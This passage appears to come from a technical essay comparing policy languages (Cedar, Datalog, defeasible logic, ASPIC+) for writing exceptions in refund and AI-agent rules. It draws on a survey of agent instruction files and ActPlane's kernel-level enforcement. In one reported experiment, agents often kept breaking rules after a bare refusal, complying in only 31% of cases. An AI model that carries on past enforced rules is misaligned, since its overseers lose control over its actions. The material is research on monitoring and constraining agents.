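Some recursive Datalog rules correspond to a grammar that generates the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Any context-free grammar can be written as a set of such rules. One set covers another exactly when its grammar generates every string that the other's does, and no algorithm can decide that for all context-free grammars. Negation makes coverage undecidable even without recursion, because Datalog rules with negation can express any first-order query about the facts.

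This is a disadvantage for policies about event graphs, which can contain any number of events. Someone can still analyse a particular simple policy, such as one with the "Tainted" rule, but a company can't rely on a tool to produce a result for every policy change, as it can with Cedar.

Analysis becomes undecidable when rules can connect an unlimited number of records, and undercutters alone don't cause this. Suppose the refund policy uses a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the clock had reset. With n facts there are at most 2ⁿ cases, so a solver can search them for one in which two versions of the policy disagree. The engine can then quickly confirm any case the solver finds. This works for Cedar, defeasible logic, and ASPIC+ with the grounded extension.

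An author could write named undercutters and compile them into Cedar. For the photo, the clock and the manager, this produces the same policy, with its nested "unless" clause, that an author would write by hand. Cedar has no intermediate conclusions, so a compiler has to copy each attacker's conditions into the rule it attacks, which can make larger policies unwieldy. If every argument has two attackers of its own, the number of copies doubles with each level.

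Adding intermediate conclusions to Cedar would also mean extending its proofs. When Disselkoen and colleagues published their account, the Lean model of the language had 1,673 lines and the proofs about it had 5,714. That work uncovered four bugs in the validator, and automated tests, some against the model and some of other properties, found 21 more in Cedar's components. A more expressive language would need the same effort again before anyone could trust its analysis as much.

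### How many rules one exception touches

The cost that policy authors notice most is the number of changes they have to make. Suppose ten rules rely on photos, and the shop wants to stop counting photos that predate delivery:

- In Cedar, the author edits ten permits. A single forbid rule would also work, but it has to list every ground that doesn't depend on photos.
- Dogwood requires the same ten edits. If the exception depends on the session's history, the ten permits also use up ten of the 25 temporal policies that AWS allows per engine.
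- In Datalog, the author adds one rule, provided that all ten rules use the same name for the ground.
- In defeasible logic, the author adds one rule, provided that all ten rules already have "photoCounts" as a premise.
- With side-claims, the author adds a premise to ten rules, and someone has to supply evidence for it in every case.

In ASPIC+, the number of undercutters needed to disable a group of rules depends on how the rules are named. Ten rules with different names require ten undercutters. But Yuste-Ginel's definition doesn't require each rule to have its own name, so ten rules could share the name "photos are good evidence", and one undercutter would then disable all of them.

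The numbers for Datalog and defeasible logic are low only if the author realises beforehand that photos might stop counting and gives all ten rules a common ground or premise. Otherwise, the author has to edit all ten rules for the first exception, as in Cedar, and saves work only on later ones.

A Cedar author can get a similar saving by moving the exception out of the policy. Mondl and colleagues note that companies often use Cedar together with a store of data about users and resources. A program could work out whether each photo counts and put the answer in that store, and the ten permits would then check a single field. But, as with Dogwood's temporal conditions, Cedar's solver couldn't find a mistake in how the program fills in that field.

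### The rules people write for agents

Whether these differences matter depends on how often real policies need such exceptions. The best evidence comes from a survey done for ActPlane, which enforces rules in the operating system's kernel. Zheng and colleagues collected 84 agent instruction files from 64 popular software projects and split them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were instructions to do or not do something, and ActPlane could enforce 607 of those.

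A language model translated all 607 into ActPlane's language, and 214 of the translations (35%) contain the word "unless". Many of these "unless" conditions are probably prerequisites rather than reasons to distrust evidence. For example, one rule from a real project stops the agent from committing code unless the tests have passed since the source files last changed.

Like FORGE's rule about security scans, that rule still handles a simple case of undercutting, because a new edit cancels the old test result. It can do this without a named rule because the exception is obvious and a single condition covers it.

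There is little sign of exceptions to exceptions in the translated rules. About 74% of the rules have at most two clauses, and none of the 607 translations use ActPlane's commands for removing a warning label from data. Zheng and colleagues expected those commands to go unused, because they are mainly useful in long sessions where too many labels pile up.

Missing context was a much more common problem. Of the 1,127 rules that concern something a computer can observe, only 26% state everything needed to enforce them. Most of the others depend on facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". The people who write these rules would benefit more from a better way to fill in such details than from a better theory of exceptions.

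The survey is limited evidence about undercutting. It covers only programming projects, and the files describe how agents should work, not when they should believe a customer. Zheng and colleagues also didn't classify exceptions by whether they defeat evidence or forbid an action. But the Dutch police's fraud rules support the same conclusion, since the people who wrote them found rebuttals and ordinary premises sufficient.

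### When names are worth having

Negated conditions are enough when the exceptions are few and foreseeable. In that case, Cedar's "unless" clauses give the right verdicts, and a solver can check them. Even an unforeseen exception may require only a few edits if one person maintains the whole policy. Naming rules or grounds becomes more useful when many rules share the same evidence, when several people write the exceptions, or when refusals must come with an explanation.

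When a policy has several authors, names let a fraud team add the exception about photo dates without editing the refund team's rules. But not everyone should be able to add every exception. An undercutter against a ground for a refund makes the policy stricter, while an undercutter against that undercutter makes it more permissive. The fraud team might be free to add the exception about dates, but only someone with authority to approve refunds should add the one about reset clocks.

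ActPlane similarly lets an agent add rules for itself and its helpers, but the agent can't remove rules from a higher authority or create a label that would satisfy the "unless" condition in such a rule. ASPIC+ needs a comparable control over who may attack which rule, because ranking a rule highly doesn't protect it from an undercutter. Yuste-Ginel's definition offers simple protection because it lets some rules go unnamed, and nobody can undercut an unnamed rule.

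Zheng and colleagues tested whether agents comply after a refusal, with and without an explanation. They replayed 114 recorded attempts to break a rule and let the agent continue after ActPlane intervened. With a bare refusal, ActPlane detected 75% of the violations, but the agent then complied in only 31% of those cases. When the refusal included a reason and advice on what to do instead, ActPlane detected a similar share (77%), and the agent complied in 98% of those cases.

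Among the 76 attempts that broke no rule, the number that ended in a wrongful intervention rose from 1 with bare refusals to 18 with explanations. Overly broad rules caused 17 of the 18, so a likely reason for the increase is that agents obeyed a clear explanation even when the rule behind it was wrong.

This is a reason to explain refusals, but not necessarily to name rules. ActPlane explains a refusal with a sentence that the rule's author attaches to the rule, such as "Run `go test ./...` before committing", and other policy engines could do the same for their prohibitions. An undercut ground is harder to explain this way. If an "unless" clause disables the only permit in a Cedar policy, no rule matches, so the engine has no attached explanation to show. With a named undercutter, the engine can report that the photo failed because of its date, and the customer can reply that the camera's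 clock had reset.
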